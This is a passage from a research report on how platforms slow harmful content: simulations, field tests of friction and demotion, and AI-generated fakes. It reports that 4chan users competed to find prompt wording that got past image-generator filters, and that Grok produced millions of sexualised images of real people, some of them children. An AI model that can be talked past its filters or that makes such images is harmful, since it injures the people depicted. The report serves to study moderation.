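In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) modeled the spread of three hateful posts on Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. Each post had between 2,200 and 3,000 reposts. A language model predicted how likely each user was to repost, based on descriptions of the user, their connections and the post. In the simulations, holding the posts back for 5 to 30 minutes before they could spread prevented less than 1.5% of their spread. A six-hour hold prevented 42% on average, but also reduced the spread of a harmless entertainment post by 13%.

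The 42% must be reposts that are lost rather than delayed. The simulation cannot establish whether real users would forget a post they might have seen six hours earlier. Huang considers such long holds impractical.

### Who sees a false story before anyone acts

A delay matters more if the people most likely to believe a story see it first. Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, investigated this for 139 popular news articles, 37 of which professional fact-checkers rated false or misleading. Within two days of each article's publication, about 90 Americans judged whether it was true. The researchers then estimated the political views of the Twitter users whom the article could have reached, and combined the two sets of data:

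likely believers = the sum, over all political groups, of (users exposed) × (share who believe the article)

If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see an article that 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives believe, the article has 50 likely believers.

The average false article reached half of its likely believers within three hours and 61% within six. Of those who saw it in the first hour, 42.8% were likely to believe it, compared with 37.7% in the 24th hour. Believers therefore tend to see false stories slightly earlier than other people, but late removal misses believers mainly because the whole audience sees the stories early.

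These times also depend on an assumption about how soon followers see a tweet. Twitter did not reveal who saw a tweet or when, so Tokita and colleagues counted every follower as exposed and gave each one a random delay, averaging about two hours. If followers actually see tweets sooner, there is even less time to act.

The researchers then simulated three kinds of measure on the 37 false articles. The table gives the average reductions if a platform acts as soon as an article appears.

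| Measure | Assumed effect on each user | Reduction in likely believers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing friction | 75% less likely to retweet | 16.5% |
| Fact-check label | 25% less likely to retweet, 17% less likely to believe | 22.4% |
| Light demotion | 25% less likely to see each tweet | 21.7% |
| Heavy demotion | 75% less likely to see each tweet | 68.2% |

Friction stops three-quarters of retweets but achieves surprisingly little, partly because accounts with large followings often shared the articles first. Labels have even less effect on spread. If 17% fewer people believe an article, that alone accounts for most of the 22.4% reduction, and exposure falls by only about 6.5%. Demotion works better because it also applies to the original tweets.

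All the measures quickly become less effective the later they start. Heavy demotion protects 60% or more of likely believers if it begins within an hour, but 25% or less if it begins after ten hours. Since heavy demotion hides three-quarters of tweets, deleting all of them at ten hours would probably protect little more than a third of likely believers. At that point, the choice between deletion and demotion matters much less than the delay.

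Limits on resharing can also reduce harmless spread more than hateful spread. In Huang's simulation, blocking all reposts of reposts removed only 11.7% of the spread of the hateful posts but 74% of the spread of the entertainment post. This is because between 84% and 93% of the hateful posts' reposts came directly from the original post, while the entertainment post spread through long chains. The comparison includes just three hateful posts. Three others that Huang examined, with more explicit content, also spread through long chains, so the pattern is not a general property of hate speech.

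Tokita and colleagues took the effects of friction and labels from experiments, but chose the demotion percentages themselves because they knew of no public studies to base them on. They also assumed that the platform identifies every false article once the delay is over, and that people who decide not to retweet an article do not post the link themselves. At the time, most posts in the feed came from accounts that users followed. Demotion would affect more of the spread on a platform that mostly recommends posts from strangers.

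### Limits that apply to every post

A platform can avoid the delay of identifying harmful posts by slowing the spread of all posts. One way is to hold any post that reaches a certain level of engagement until a moderator approves it. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) simulates this for anti-vaccine pages and groups on Facebook. The simulation covers 119 weeks, and Facebook begins removing posts in week 53. The percentages below are relative to engagement in a simulation of Facebook's removals alone.

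| Added measure | Pages, weeks 60 / 90 / 119 | Groups, weeks 60 / 90 / 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at 100 engagements | −48% / −30% / −36% | −6% / −9% / −22% |
| Hold at 500 engagements | −6% / +3% / +4% | +2% / −7% / +2% |
| Five times as many moderators at the start | −52% / −24% / +10% | −69% / −44% / −4% |

The effect of a hold depends heavily on its engagement threshold. In the calibrated model, about 28% of pages initially average more than 100 engagements per post, but only 3% average more than 500. Almost no groups average even 100, so a hold at that level has little effect on them until their engagement grows. However, Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that reviewing every post with 100 engagements may not be feasible at scale because of the amount of work involved.

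The simulation also favors the circuit breaker because it never lets a post pass the threshold, as though moderators never approved one. That may be reasonable for anti-vaccine posts, but a real circuit breaker would hold every popular post on Facebook, and moderators would have to release the harmless ones quickly.

Friction doesn't require moderators. Jahn and colleagues simulated its effect on the quality of what people share, using 1,000 artificial users whose feeds each hold 15 posts. An active user is equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from the feed. Users choose what to reshare by how engaging it is, which in the model is unrelated to quality. Friction stops a random fraction f of reshares.

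Friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality, because it blocked good and bad posts equally often. Quality improved only when the researchers assumed that a prompt, such as a short quiz on the platform's rules, also teaches people to recognise quality. If friction stopped one reshare in ten and users always applied what they had learned, average quality rose by more than a third, to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. More friction brought no further improvement, because it also blocked reshares by people who had learned to choose better posts.

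The model assumes that users learn from prompts and can apply what they learned indefinitely after a single one, although not necessarily every time. Even in the best case, the correlation between a post's quality and its popularity was only 0.139, so low-quality posts could still become very popular. For friction to reduce harmful posts in particular, a platform must either target them or change what people choose to share.

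### When users respond to moderation

Broniatowski and colleagues' simulation is unusual in letting users look elsewhere for content that a platform has removed. Facebook's removal policy reduced the number of anti-vaccine posts by 51% in pages and 63% in groups compared with the earlier trend. But engagement with pages returned to its expected level several times, and engagement in groups averaged 52% more than expected. The simulation matched these data best when the researchers assumed that removals increase demand for the remaining anti-vaccine content.

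The assumption that people turn unmet demand into new engagement changes the long-term value of removal. With five times as many moderators at the start, engagement with pages is 52% lower in week 60 but 10% higher in week 119. A simulation without displaced demand would miss this rebound. If people were five times less likely to turn their unmet demand into new engagement, the final reduction would be 54% for pages and 68% for groups. The comparison unfairly favors the circuit breaker in this respect, because only removals create unmet demand in the model, and people who cannot engage with a held post do not look for another.

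Preventing a person's first contact with harmful material might also prevent them from endorsing more of it later. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 users who had posted under hashtags calling COVID-19 a hoax. Immediately after endorsing one conspiracy theory, users were nearly 20 times as likely to endorse another as those who had not endorsed any. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of people who endorse such theories, but if some of it is causal, stopping one endorsement also prevents later ones.

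The researchers built this pattern into a simulation of the users' real retweet and reply network. They tested lockouts that temporarily stop people from posting after they endorse a theory, "shadow bans" that hide conspiracy posts from others, and warnings before a first endorsement.

| Measure | Reduction in cumulative adoption |
|---|---|
| Four-hour lockout | About 8% |
| One-week lockout | 69% |
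| Shadow ban that catches 95% of conspiracy posts | 82% |
| Warning that stops 50% of first endorsements | 73% |

Cumulative adoption is the share of users who have endorsed each theory, summed over the whole simulation. It falls if fewer people endorse a theory or if the same people endorse it later. If everyone endorsed a theory halfway through the simulation instead of at the start, the measure would fall by half, even though the final number of endorsers would be the same. Some of the 69% reduction for a one-week lockout may therefore come from people endorsing theories later, not from fewer people endorsing them.

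The warning depends on even stronger assumptions. Tschofenig and colleagues chose the 50% rate from several possible ones, and in their model anyone who heeds a warning becomes permanently immune to that theory, so no user hesitates today and endorses it next week. The comparison still supports acting before people share, because a lockout begins only after a user's endorsement has reached others and made that user more susceptible. But someone who has never endorsed a theory may respond to a warning very differently from a committed member of an anti-vaccine group, who may go to another group.

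### What it takes to test a simulation

Researchers usually check a simulation by running it without any intervention and comparing the result with real data. In this test, Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model produces 10.8 million posts, close to the 10.4 million in the data, although it uses only each event's first posts and the follower counts of those who posted later. The match makes the estimate of how much spread remains after four hours more credible, but it is not evidence of how people would behave with a circuit breaker in place.

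*If It Looks Like a User (2026)* compares the effects of removing users from a dataset of Italian posts about vaccines and from 50 simulated versions of it. The researchers ranked users by their role in spreading low-quality content and removed them one at a time. With all four ranking methods, low-quality resharing fell in much the same way in the real and simulated data, so the simulation reproduces how far such content depends on a few influential users. In both cases, though, the researchers deleted users from a finished record, so banned users could not open new accounts and nobody else could take their place.

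Some simulations also leave out the main way posts spread. Huang found that even if every user reposted everything from the accounts they followed, the simulation would reach only 8–24% of the real size of the hateful cascades. Most people who reposted the hateful posts were not connected through other reposters, and Huang suggests they probably found the posts through Bluesky's feeds. Truong and colleagues' simulation also leaves out recommendations to strangers, so neither simulation can show what happens when a platform stops recommending a post, which is the most common proposal for a circuit breaker.

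Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Twitter could settle the question by introducing the measures in some places but not others and comparing how misinformation spreads. They considered this impractical for outside researchers and ethically premature, since it would impose untested restrictions on millions of people. Twitter may also have already been using some of these measures in 2020 without disclosing it, in which case the simulated reductions would be in addition to any those measures had achieved.

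## Field tests of sharing limits and friction

Several platforms have slowed sharing, but rarely in the way Bak-Coleman and colleagues proposed, which was to slow it in some places and not others. Most changes applied to every user at once, so the evidence comes from comparing figures from before and after. Those figures also reflect other events at the time, such as an election or a pandemic. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but the largest ones tested milder measures.

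### WhatsApp's forwarding caps

WhatsApp began capping forwards in July 2018, after rumours had led to killings in India, according to DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019). Users could forward a message to 20 chats at once, or to five in India, which had 200 million of WhatsApp's 1.5 billion users (Fortune, 2018). In India the company also removed the quick forward button next to photos and videos. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) explained that Indians forwarded more than people in any other country. After a six-month test, the company extended the limit of five worldwide in January 2019.

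In April 2020, WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limits so that users could send a message that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. The company announced the change in *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020), where it also reported that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards worldwide by 25%. Later that month, it said that the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

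Neither figure shows that harmful content declined. WhatsApp can count forwards, but its encryption prevents it from sorting them by content. If five in every 100 forwards were harmful, a 25% fall could have removed all five or none. WhatsApp said that many forwards were helpful information, jokes or prayers, and that people had used the app to organise public support for health workers.

Part of the 70% drop follows directly from the limit. Someone who used to forward such a message to five chats and now forwards it to one sends 80% fewer copies, whatever the message contains. The pandemic may also have contributed, since WhatsApp introduced the limit after a significant increase in forwarding, some of which might have faded anyway. Both figures exclude anything that users save and send as a new message.

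The 25% reduction is some evidence that a cap does more than delay messages. If users had only postponed their forwards, the total would soon have recovered. WhatsApp reported a significant reduction after six months of testing, which suggests that many forwards never happened. Those may have been mostly forwards of ordinary messages, though, and the most viral messages may still have reached nearly everyone. In the simulation of WhatsApp groups, a limit of five slowed highly viral messages but hardly reduced their final reach.

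MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) said the 2020 limit was meant to give the truth a chance to catch up. Testing whether it did would require data on how long messages took to spread before and after the change, which a count of forwards doesn't provide.

### Twitter's prompt to quote

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button so that it opened a box inviting users to add a comment, instead of sharing the post at once. Users could leave the box empty to post an ordinary retweet, so the only compulsory friction was an extra tap.

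Twitter (2020) reported in November that retweets had fallen by 23% and quote tweets had risen by 26%, and that together they had fallen by 20%. These percentages imply that quote tweets had made up only about 6% of sharing. For every 100 shares before the change, Twitter lost about 22 retweets and gained fewer than two quote tweets.

A change that affects everyone compounds over the generations of a cascade, so the prompt deterred a smaller share of users than the 20% fall in reshares suggests. In the Hawkes model, a 20% fall requires cutting n* by only 6% if it starts at 0.75, or by 12% if it starts at 0.44.

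The comparison has no control group and covers an election, which is an unusual time. In a sample of 86,334 US users, the trend in retweeting weakened when the prompt began and strengthened after it ended. But the trends in original tweets and replies did the same, although the prompt did not apply to them, so political events probably explain some of the change in retweeting too.

Twitter argued that the prompt had slowed misleading information because it had reduced sharing overall. This is true only if misleading posts also lost shares. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, examined more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that the prompt significantly reduced sharing. Morales reports in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023) that retweets of the outlets fell by more than 15% on average. The drop was no larger, and perhaps slightly smaller, for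 outlets where misinformation is common. The prompt therefore probably reduced the amount of misinformation in circulation but not the proportion of misinformation in the news that people saw.

The effect also differed by politics. Retweets fell by more than 20% for liberal outlets but only 5% for conservative ones, mainly because conservative users changed their behaviour less. Twitter's prompt therefore shifted the mix of shared news to the right, even though it treated every post identically. This matters because supporters often present content-neutral friction, which requires no judgment about what is true, as a way to avoid accusations of bias.

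Twitter withdrew the prompt on 16 December. It had hoped that users would add their own thoughts, but 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. In a statement quoted by Input, the company said of the more thoughtful sharing it had hoped for, "We don't believe this happened." Its stated reason was the poor quality of the comments, not a recovery in sharing, and the prompt seems to have reduced the volume of reshares.

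During the same weeks, Twitter tested a limit on recommendations. It stopped showing users posts from strangers on the grounds that someone they followed had liked the post or followed its author. The change made no statistically significant difference to the prevalence of misinformation, and Twitter reversed it in November because it kept people from discovering new accounts and conversations. But prevalence is a proportion, so it would not change if true and false posts lost the same fraction of their audience, even though fewer people would see each false post.

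### Measures aimed at suspect content

A platform can also add friction only to posts it already doubts. TikTok worked with Irrational Labs, a behavioural-science company, on a pair of prompts for videos whose claims fact-checkers could not verify. Irrational Labs' *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* reports 24% fewer shares than in a control group. The control group makes this stronger evidence than Twitter's before-and-after figures, but Irrational Labs was assessing its own design, and its summary gives neither the number of users nor the length of the test. TikTok decided to introduce the prompts worldwide because of the result.

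Such prompts have the same timing problem as removal, because a fact-checker has to examine the video first. If three-quarters of a video's shares come before the prompt appears, a 24% cut in the remainder reduces the total by only 6%. Shares also matter less on TikTok than on Twitter, since most viewers find videos through the recommendation feed. The prompts may also discourage people from sharing true claims that fact-checkers could not verify.

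Facebook's measures around the 2020 election changed how its news feed ranked content. At about the start of November, the company introduced 63 temporary changes to the feed, which it called "break glass" measures. One of them gave more weight to an internal score of news publishers' quality, so that authoritative outlets appeared more prominently, according to a New York Times report summarised by Gizmodo. A study whose senior author was Przemyslaw Grabowicz of University College Dublin found that the measures cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to the university. By March 2021, the feed was again promoting a higher proportion of untrustworthy news.

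Facebook made so many changes at once that the 24% cannot be attributed to any one of them, and no group of users was left unaffected for comparison. The measures also affected an experiment that did have a control group. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter that Tech Policy Press dates to September 2024, re-examined a study of Facebook's news feed algorithm during the election. The study's control group used the normal feed, but the emergency measures had reduced the misinformation in that feed, so readers could have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm limited misinformation better than it did.

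Ershov and Morales compared the two companies' approaches in a 2021 version of their paper. Facebook's change reduced sharing more for outlets with poor records of accuracy, while Twitter's reduced it more for outlets with good ones. The main advantage of demoting particular sources over slowing all sharing is that it can reduce the spread of inaccurate outlets most, but this depends on the platform judging the sources correctly.

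Reducing exposure to misinformation does not necessarily change what people believe. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports a months-long experiment that reduced consenting users' exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure in their feeds fell by about 70%, but the researchers found no measurable effect on numerous outcomes they had specified in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. Most users had seen little of it to begin with. The result gives reason to doubt that modest sharing limits change political attitudes, but it provides little evidence about fake fire reports or scams, which can do harm in a single viewing.

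### Randomized tests of prompts

The largest randomized trials tested ads that reminded people to think about accuracy (Lin and Pennycook, 2024, *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*). This is a weaker intervention than friction, because the ads appeared in the feed and did not interrupt anyone who was about to share a post. A team at Meta ran the trial on Facebook, and academics ran the one on Twitter.

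| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 33,043,471 | 75,763 |
| Period | Three weeks in early 2023 | 8, 9 and 22 days in 2021 and 2022 |
| Advertisements per user | 3.2 in total | 2.9 a day |
| Effect among recent sharers of misinformation | 2.6% fewer shared any in the next hour | 3.7% fewer low-quality retweets |
| Effect on other posts | Not significant | Not significant |

The Twitter column combines three experiments on active users who had recently shared dubious material. Only about 60% of the users assigned to see the advertisements saw one, and among those who did, the estimated reduction was 6.3%. A fourth experiment, on people who had not recently shared low-quality content, found no significant effect, and neither did the Facebook trial among people who had shared no misinformation in the previous week.

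On Facebook, the effect was no longer detectable by the end of the three-week trial. Over the whole period, the advertisements made no detectable difference to whether people shared misinformation, even among those who had shared it before. A weekly reminder seems to influence what people share for one browsing session at most.

The percentages are small partly because individual randomization does not capture the effect on later generations of a cascade. When a user in the treatment group does not share a post, that user's followers do not see it, whichever group they belong to. If every potential sharer were 2.6% less likely to pass on a post, a cascade with an n* of 0.75 would shrink by about 7%, and with a 6.3% reduction it would shrink by 16%. These are upper estimates, since the prompt would have to work at every step, including on people who rarely share misinformation and did not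 respond in the trials.

Added steps have larger effects in experiments outside the normal feed. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, recruited 3,501 US Twitter users for a paid survey during the 2022 midterm campaign. Participants saw two true and two false political tweets and could choose one to share on their own accounts. Without an added step, 28.0% chose a false tweet and 29.7% chose a true one.

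| Step before the decision to share | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that sharing will need an extra click | −3.6 points | No change |
| Warning that a lot of false news is circulating | −11.5 points | +8.1 points |
| Offer of fact-checks of the false tweets | −13.6 points | −7.8 points |
| Request to judge each tweet's accuracy and politics | −14.1 points | No significant change |

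The extra click, the purest form of friction here, reduced the sharing of false tweets by about 13%. The warning looks better still because it also increased the sharing of true tweets, but that increase might be smaller on a real platform. Participants could share only one tweet, so anyone the warning steered away from a false tweet could easily pick a true one instead, whereas users of a real platform can share more than one post.

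The study also contains accidental evidence about friction. To limit the real spread of the false tweets, the researchers required two further clicks after participants chose to share. In the group with no other added steps, 57.7% said they would share a tweet, 13.9% clicked the next button and 11.3% completed the process. Some of those who dropped out may never have intended to share, but the loss is so large that the position and number of clicks probably matter a great deal.

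Other online experiments produce even larger effects. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), 22–34% of participants who had chosen to share disinformation no longer chose to do so after a nudge, depending on its design. That reduction is several times what the advertisements achieved. Participants in an experiment have to read the prompt, while users scrolling through a feed can ignore it. The experiment also compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, and some might have changed their minds because someone asked them again.

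Evidence from live platforms is scarcer. The Prosocial Design Network (2025), which reviews research on platform design, rated the evidence for accuracy prompts as convincing, largely because of the Facebook and Twitter trials. It knew of only one study of other kinds of friction in news sharing, that of Twitter's quote prompt. Platforms have probably run many more tests than they have published.

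### Demotion in a search engine

The strongest randomized evidence for reducing exposure comes from an experiment that researchers ran with DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, over twelve weeks in early 2023. It covered searches about Russia and Ukraine in six languages, and used 463,024 results pages that linked to at least one of eleven Russian state-affiliated sites with a record of publishing false information. The software randomly assigned each page to one of nine treatments or a control condition.

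Two treatments demoted the sites. Strong demotion moved each link down by about eight places on average, and weak demotion by about six. Six treatments added an information panel with text from Wikipedia, using three messages in two positions on the page. The last treatment displayed a row of related news stories.

| Treatment | Effect on clicks to misinformation sites |
|---|---|
| Strong demotion | From 5.84% of pages to 2.90%, a fall of 50% |
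| Weak demotion | A fall of 29% |
| Information panels | No significant effect |
| Related news stories | No significant effect |

People clicked on links in the panels on fewer than 0.3% of pages. The news stories increased clicks on news by about 40%, but people read them in addition to the misinformation sites, not instead of them. A fault lost the first few weeks of data on those clicks, so the 40% is partly based on estimates. Demotion did not make people significantly more likely to leave without clicking on anything.

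The reduction from strong demotion was significant in every week of the study and in seven of the ten countries with the most data, all but Australia, France and Ukraine. The two reductions fall between the 25% and 75% that Tokita and colleagues assumed for light and heavy demotion in their simulation of Twitter, although DuckDuckGo's figures measure clicks rather than views.

This experiment tests demotion in search, not the speed of a cascade. Search engine users do not pass results on to followers, and one person's click did not bring the page to anyone else in the study. The researchers also had a list of the sites in advance, so demotion applied from the first search. A social network first has to find the post, and the simulations suggest that demotion loses most of its value in the hours this takes.

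### True news, corrections and warnings

Friction that applies to every post will also slow posts that people need, but measurements differ on how much. Twitter's quote prompt reduced retweets of reliable news outlets at least as much as those of unreliable ones, and it significantly reduced visits to the outlets' websites. In Guriev and colleagues' survey, the extra click had no effect on true tweets, and the accuracy advertisements did not significantly reduce the sharing of other posts. The Twitter results are probably the better guide to the effects of a general sharing limit, because an extra tap discourages sharing in general, unlike a reminder about accuracy, which gives people a reason to hold back false posts in particular.

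Guriev and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that went much further than any of these measures. Researchers removed all reshared content from users' feeds for three months during the 2020 election. The users knew significantly less as a result, but their political attitudes did not change. Reshares evidently carry useful information as well as rumours, so a severe limit on them keeps some useful information from users even if it also stops falsehoods.

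How the benefits of a sharing limit compare with its drawbacks depends on how different kinds of content spread. During the same election, misinformation on Facebook spread more through long chains of resharing between users than other content did, partly because moderators were concentrating on pages and groups. Under those conditions, a limit on resharing would slow misinformation more than other posts. That advantage could disappear on a platform with different moderation, and Huang found the opposite pattern in a simulation of hateful posts on Bluesky.

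None of the trials measured corrections or emergency warnings separately. An agency that already has a large audience depends less on resharing to spread a warning than a rumour does to spread. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization and more than 20 national health ministries used WhatsApp to send hundreds of millions of messages directly to people who had asked for information. A cap on forwards does not affect such messages, but it does affect a resident who tries to warn neighbours about a flood, or a relative who sends a correction to the family group that received the rumour. Exempting official accounts from the cap would help only with official warnings.

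### Habituation and evasion

Users may learn to dismiss a prompt without reading it. The Twitter advertising trials showed no sign of this over 8 to 22 days, but they used 50 different videos to keep people's attention. Lin and Pennycook consider such variety critical for long-term success. A platform that shows the same box before every share lacks that variety, though the extra tap still takes time even if users ignore the text. Platforms also have a reason to make prompts less intrusive. After testing a prompt that encouraged people to read an article before sharing it, Twitter planned to shrink the prompt for users who had already seen it once, Matyus reported for Digital Trends. The quote prompt ran for eight weeks, which is too short to show whether its effect would have lasted for years.

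Evasion is harder to measure, because a screenshot or copied text looks like an original post. Twitter's figures do show that additional quote tweets, the nearest substitute, replaced fewer than one in ten of the lost retweets. Ershov and Morales also found that visits to news sites fell, whereas they should have held up if people had moved their sharing to other platforms or posted the links themselves. Most of the lost news sharing therefore does not seem to have moved elsewhere.

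That conclusion applies to casual users facing a small inconvenience. Someone running a scam or a propaganda campaign has a much stronger reason to get around it, and may have several accounts ready. Broniatowski and colleagues' work on anti-vaccine groups suggests that committed audiences also look for replacements when a platform removes content they want.

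## AI-generated content: recorded cases and limits at the source

Someone trying to get around a sharing limit needs new material as well as spare accounts, and generative AI supplies the material. The best-documented cases involve fake sexual images, for which journalists and campaigners have published view counts or estimates of volume. Fact-checkers have also recorded several wartime fakes, usually with fewer figures. None of these cases has hourly view counts, so the timelines are better evidence of how long material stayed up than of how much attention its removal prevented.

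### Fake images of Taylor Swift

The sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread widely on X in January 2024 had already been circulating for weeks. Users of the forum 4chan were holding daily competitions to find wording that got past the filters of image generators such as Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, the network-analysis company Graphika traced the images from 4chan to Telegram and then to X. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reports that the images carried the watermark of a years-old website for fake celebrity nudes. Both accounts could be true if the website copied the images from 4chan, but nobody has publicly identified who made them.

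The first and last two dates below come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches* (2024), Bloomberg and Rappler.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January 2024 or earlier | One of the images is online |
| Wednesday 24 January | The images go viral on X |
| 17 to 19 hours after posting | X suspends the account behind the most prominent post |
| Sunday 28 January | Searches for Swift's name on X return an error |
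| Monday 29 January, evening | X restores the searches |
| Tuesday 30 January | People are still requesting fakes of Swift |

News outlets reported different view counts for the deepfake images of Taylor Swift. The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, reported more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts for one post that stayed up for about 17 hours. AFP, in the Jamaica Observer's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024), reported 47 million views for one image. NBC reported 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours. NBC may have read the counter earlier or looked at a different post, but the reports don't include enough detail to tell.

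By The Verge's figures, the post gained an average of 2.6 million views an hour, so a circuit breaker set at one million views would have triggered with about 98% of the views still to come. The post was also easy to judge because it broke X's existing rules and a reviewer would not have had to check whether an event had happened. Both facts make it a strong case for a circuit breaker. X's own features instead helped the images spread. Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X* reports that a search for "Taylor Swift AI" brought up the images and that the phrase trended in some regions.

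Nobody knows how many views the post would have gained after its 17th hour, so the share prevented by suspending the account cannot be calculated. The suspension prevented half of the total only if the post would otherwise have gained another 45 million views.

Copies stayed online after the original post was gone. People discussing the post uploaded the images to other accounts, and some reached Facebook. Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-generated media, found at least a couple of dozen different images. Matching works well with so few images, since a platform that has stored their fingerprints can block most unaltered re-uploads. Four days after the images went viral, X also blocked searches for Swift's name, but users could get around the block by putting the name in quotation marks. Ben Decker of the threat-intelligence company Memetica, who had dated the earliest image, called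 limiting searches the simplest option for a platform that cannot be sure it has removed everything.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The next large case involved far more images, but much less is known about who saw them. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that some of the photographs were of children.

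The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had made, and an AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that share gives about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. The CCDH's estimate is about 273,000 a day over 11 days, which is broadly consistent with the Times's count because it also includes men and children.

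Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH did not look at the prompts. The CCDH's total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who do not exist, and it cannot be used to determine how many of the people shown had consented.

The estimate for children is much less precise than the total. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* gives it as 23,338, which corresponds to only about 101 images in the sample. Even if the tool made no mistakes, sampling error means the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle gives the number as "at least" 23,000, although that figure is near the middle of the range.

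| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | X users are asking Grok to undress people in photographs |
| 9 January 2026 | xAI, Grok's developer, limits image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | X restricts Grok's ability to undress real people |
| June | Wired finds dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website |
| 3 December | The European Commission's investigation is still undecided |

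Reviewers could not have kept up with Grok, which was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute. At one minute per image, 190 people would have had to be on duty at all times to look at those alone, and almost 300 to look at everything Grok made. According to Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X's annual risk reports to the EU had not mentioned Grok, and one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk.

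The estimates count images, not views. Some images may have reached thousands of people and others only the person who requested them, so the Grok case is weak evidence of how AI-generated posts spread, but much better evidence of how fast one tool can produce them.

### Wartime fakes in 2026

On 16 November 2026, a video appeared to show damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Russia and Crimea, after a Ukrainian drone attack. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) identified it as AI-generated the same day. That is quick for a fact-check, but Tokita and colleagues estimated that false articles reached half of the people likely to believe them within three hours, so a same-day check can still come too late for most of those people. A fact-check on another website also does not remove the video.

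Fakes that are not about a single day's events can circulate for much longer. An AI-generated video of a sobbing Ukrainian conscript had been online since 2025 when Lead Stories found it circulating on X in August 2026. It probably used the likeness of a streamer based in Russia. A month later, Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) reported that such a fake was on Facebook "again", this time inside a compilation. This may have been a different clip, but fakes on the same theme were clearly still circulating after the earlier debunking. Known footage is also harder to match in a compilation because it makes up only part of the file.

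In a third wartime case, in August 2026, pro-Kremlin channels on Telegram spread fake videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The views may have arrived on the first morning or evenly over the two weeks, so the total doesn't support the article's claim that the case illustrates how quickly a fabrication can find an audience before fact-checkers respond. The total was small compared with that of the most prominent Swift post, which gained as many views every three minutes on average.

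### Do AI-generated posts spread further?

Cases that make the news are exceptional. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) offers a more systematic comparison, using 82,076 misleading posts on X that received a visible Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. A language model read the notes and identified 6,024 posts (7.3%) whose notes described them as AI-generated. Human coders compared pairs of posts and mostly agreed with the model.

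| AI-generated posts compared with other misleading posts | Simple average | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +40% | +12% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |

The adjusted figures come from a regression that controls for the post's topic, tone and media type, how believable and harmful it seemed, the month, and the account's followers, age and verification status. Most of the gap in impressions disappears after this adjustment, so it is explained more by other characteristics of AI-generated posts than by the use of AI itself. These posts are more likely to contain a picture or video, and about twice as likely to be entertainment. Posts with a video received 46% more reposts than posts without media, whether or not the video was AI-generated.

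The gap in reposts hardly changes, but a small difference in behaviour could produce it. In the Hawkes model, a cascade with an n* of 0.75 gets 16% more reposts if n* rises by about 4%. People who see an AI-generated falsehood are therefore perhaps slightly more likely to repost it than people who see another kind of falsehood. Even this is unproven, because the study is observational and AI-generated posts may differ in ways the regression leaves out.

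It also measures totals, not speed. A post can collect 12% more impressions with the same half-life, so these results give no reason to think that reviewers have less time to review AI-generated posts.

The sample consists almost entirely of successful posts, which together had 168 billion impressions, an average of about two million each. A note needs several volunteers to write and rate it, and a post with 200 views will rarely attract them. So the comparison is between successful AI-generated falsehoods and successful falsehoods of other kinds. If generators also produce thousands of failures for every success, the sample omits those failures, and the average AI-generated post could spread much less than the average post.

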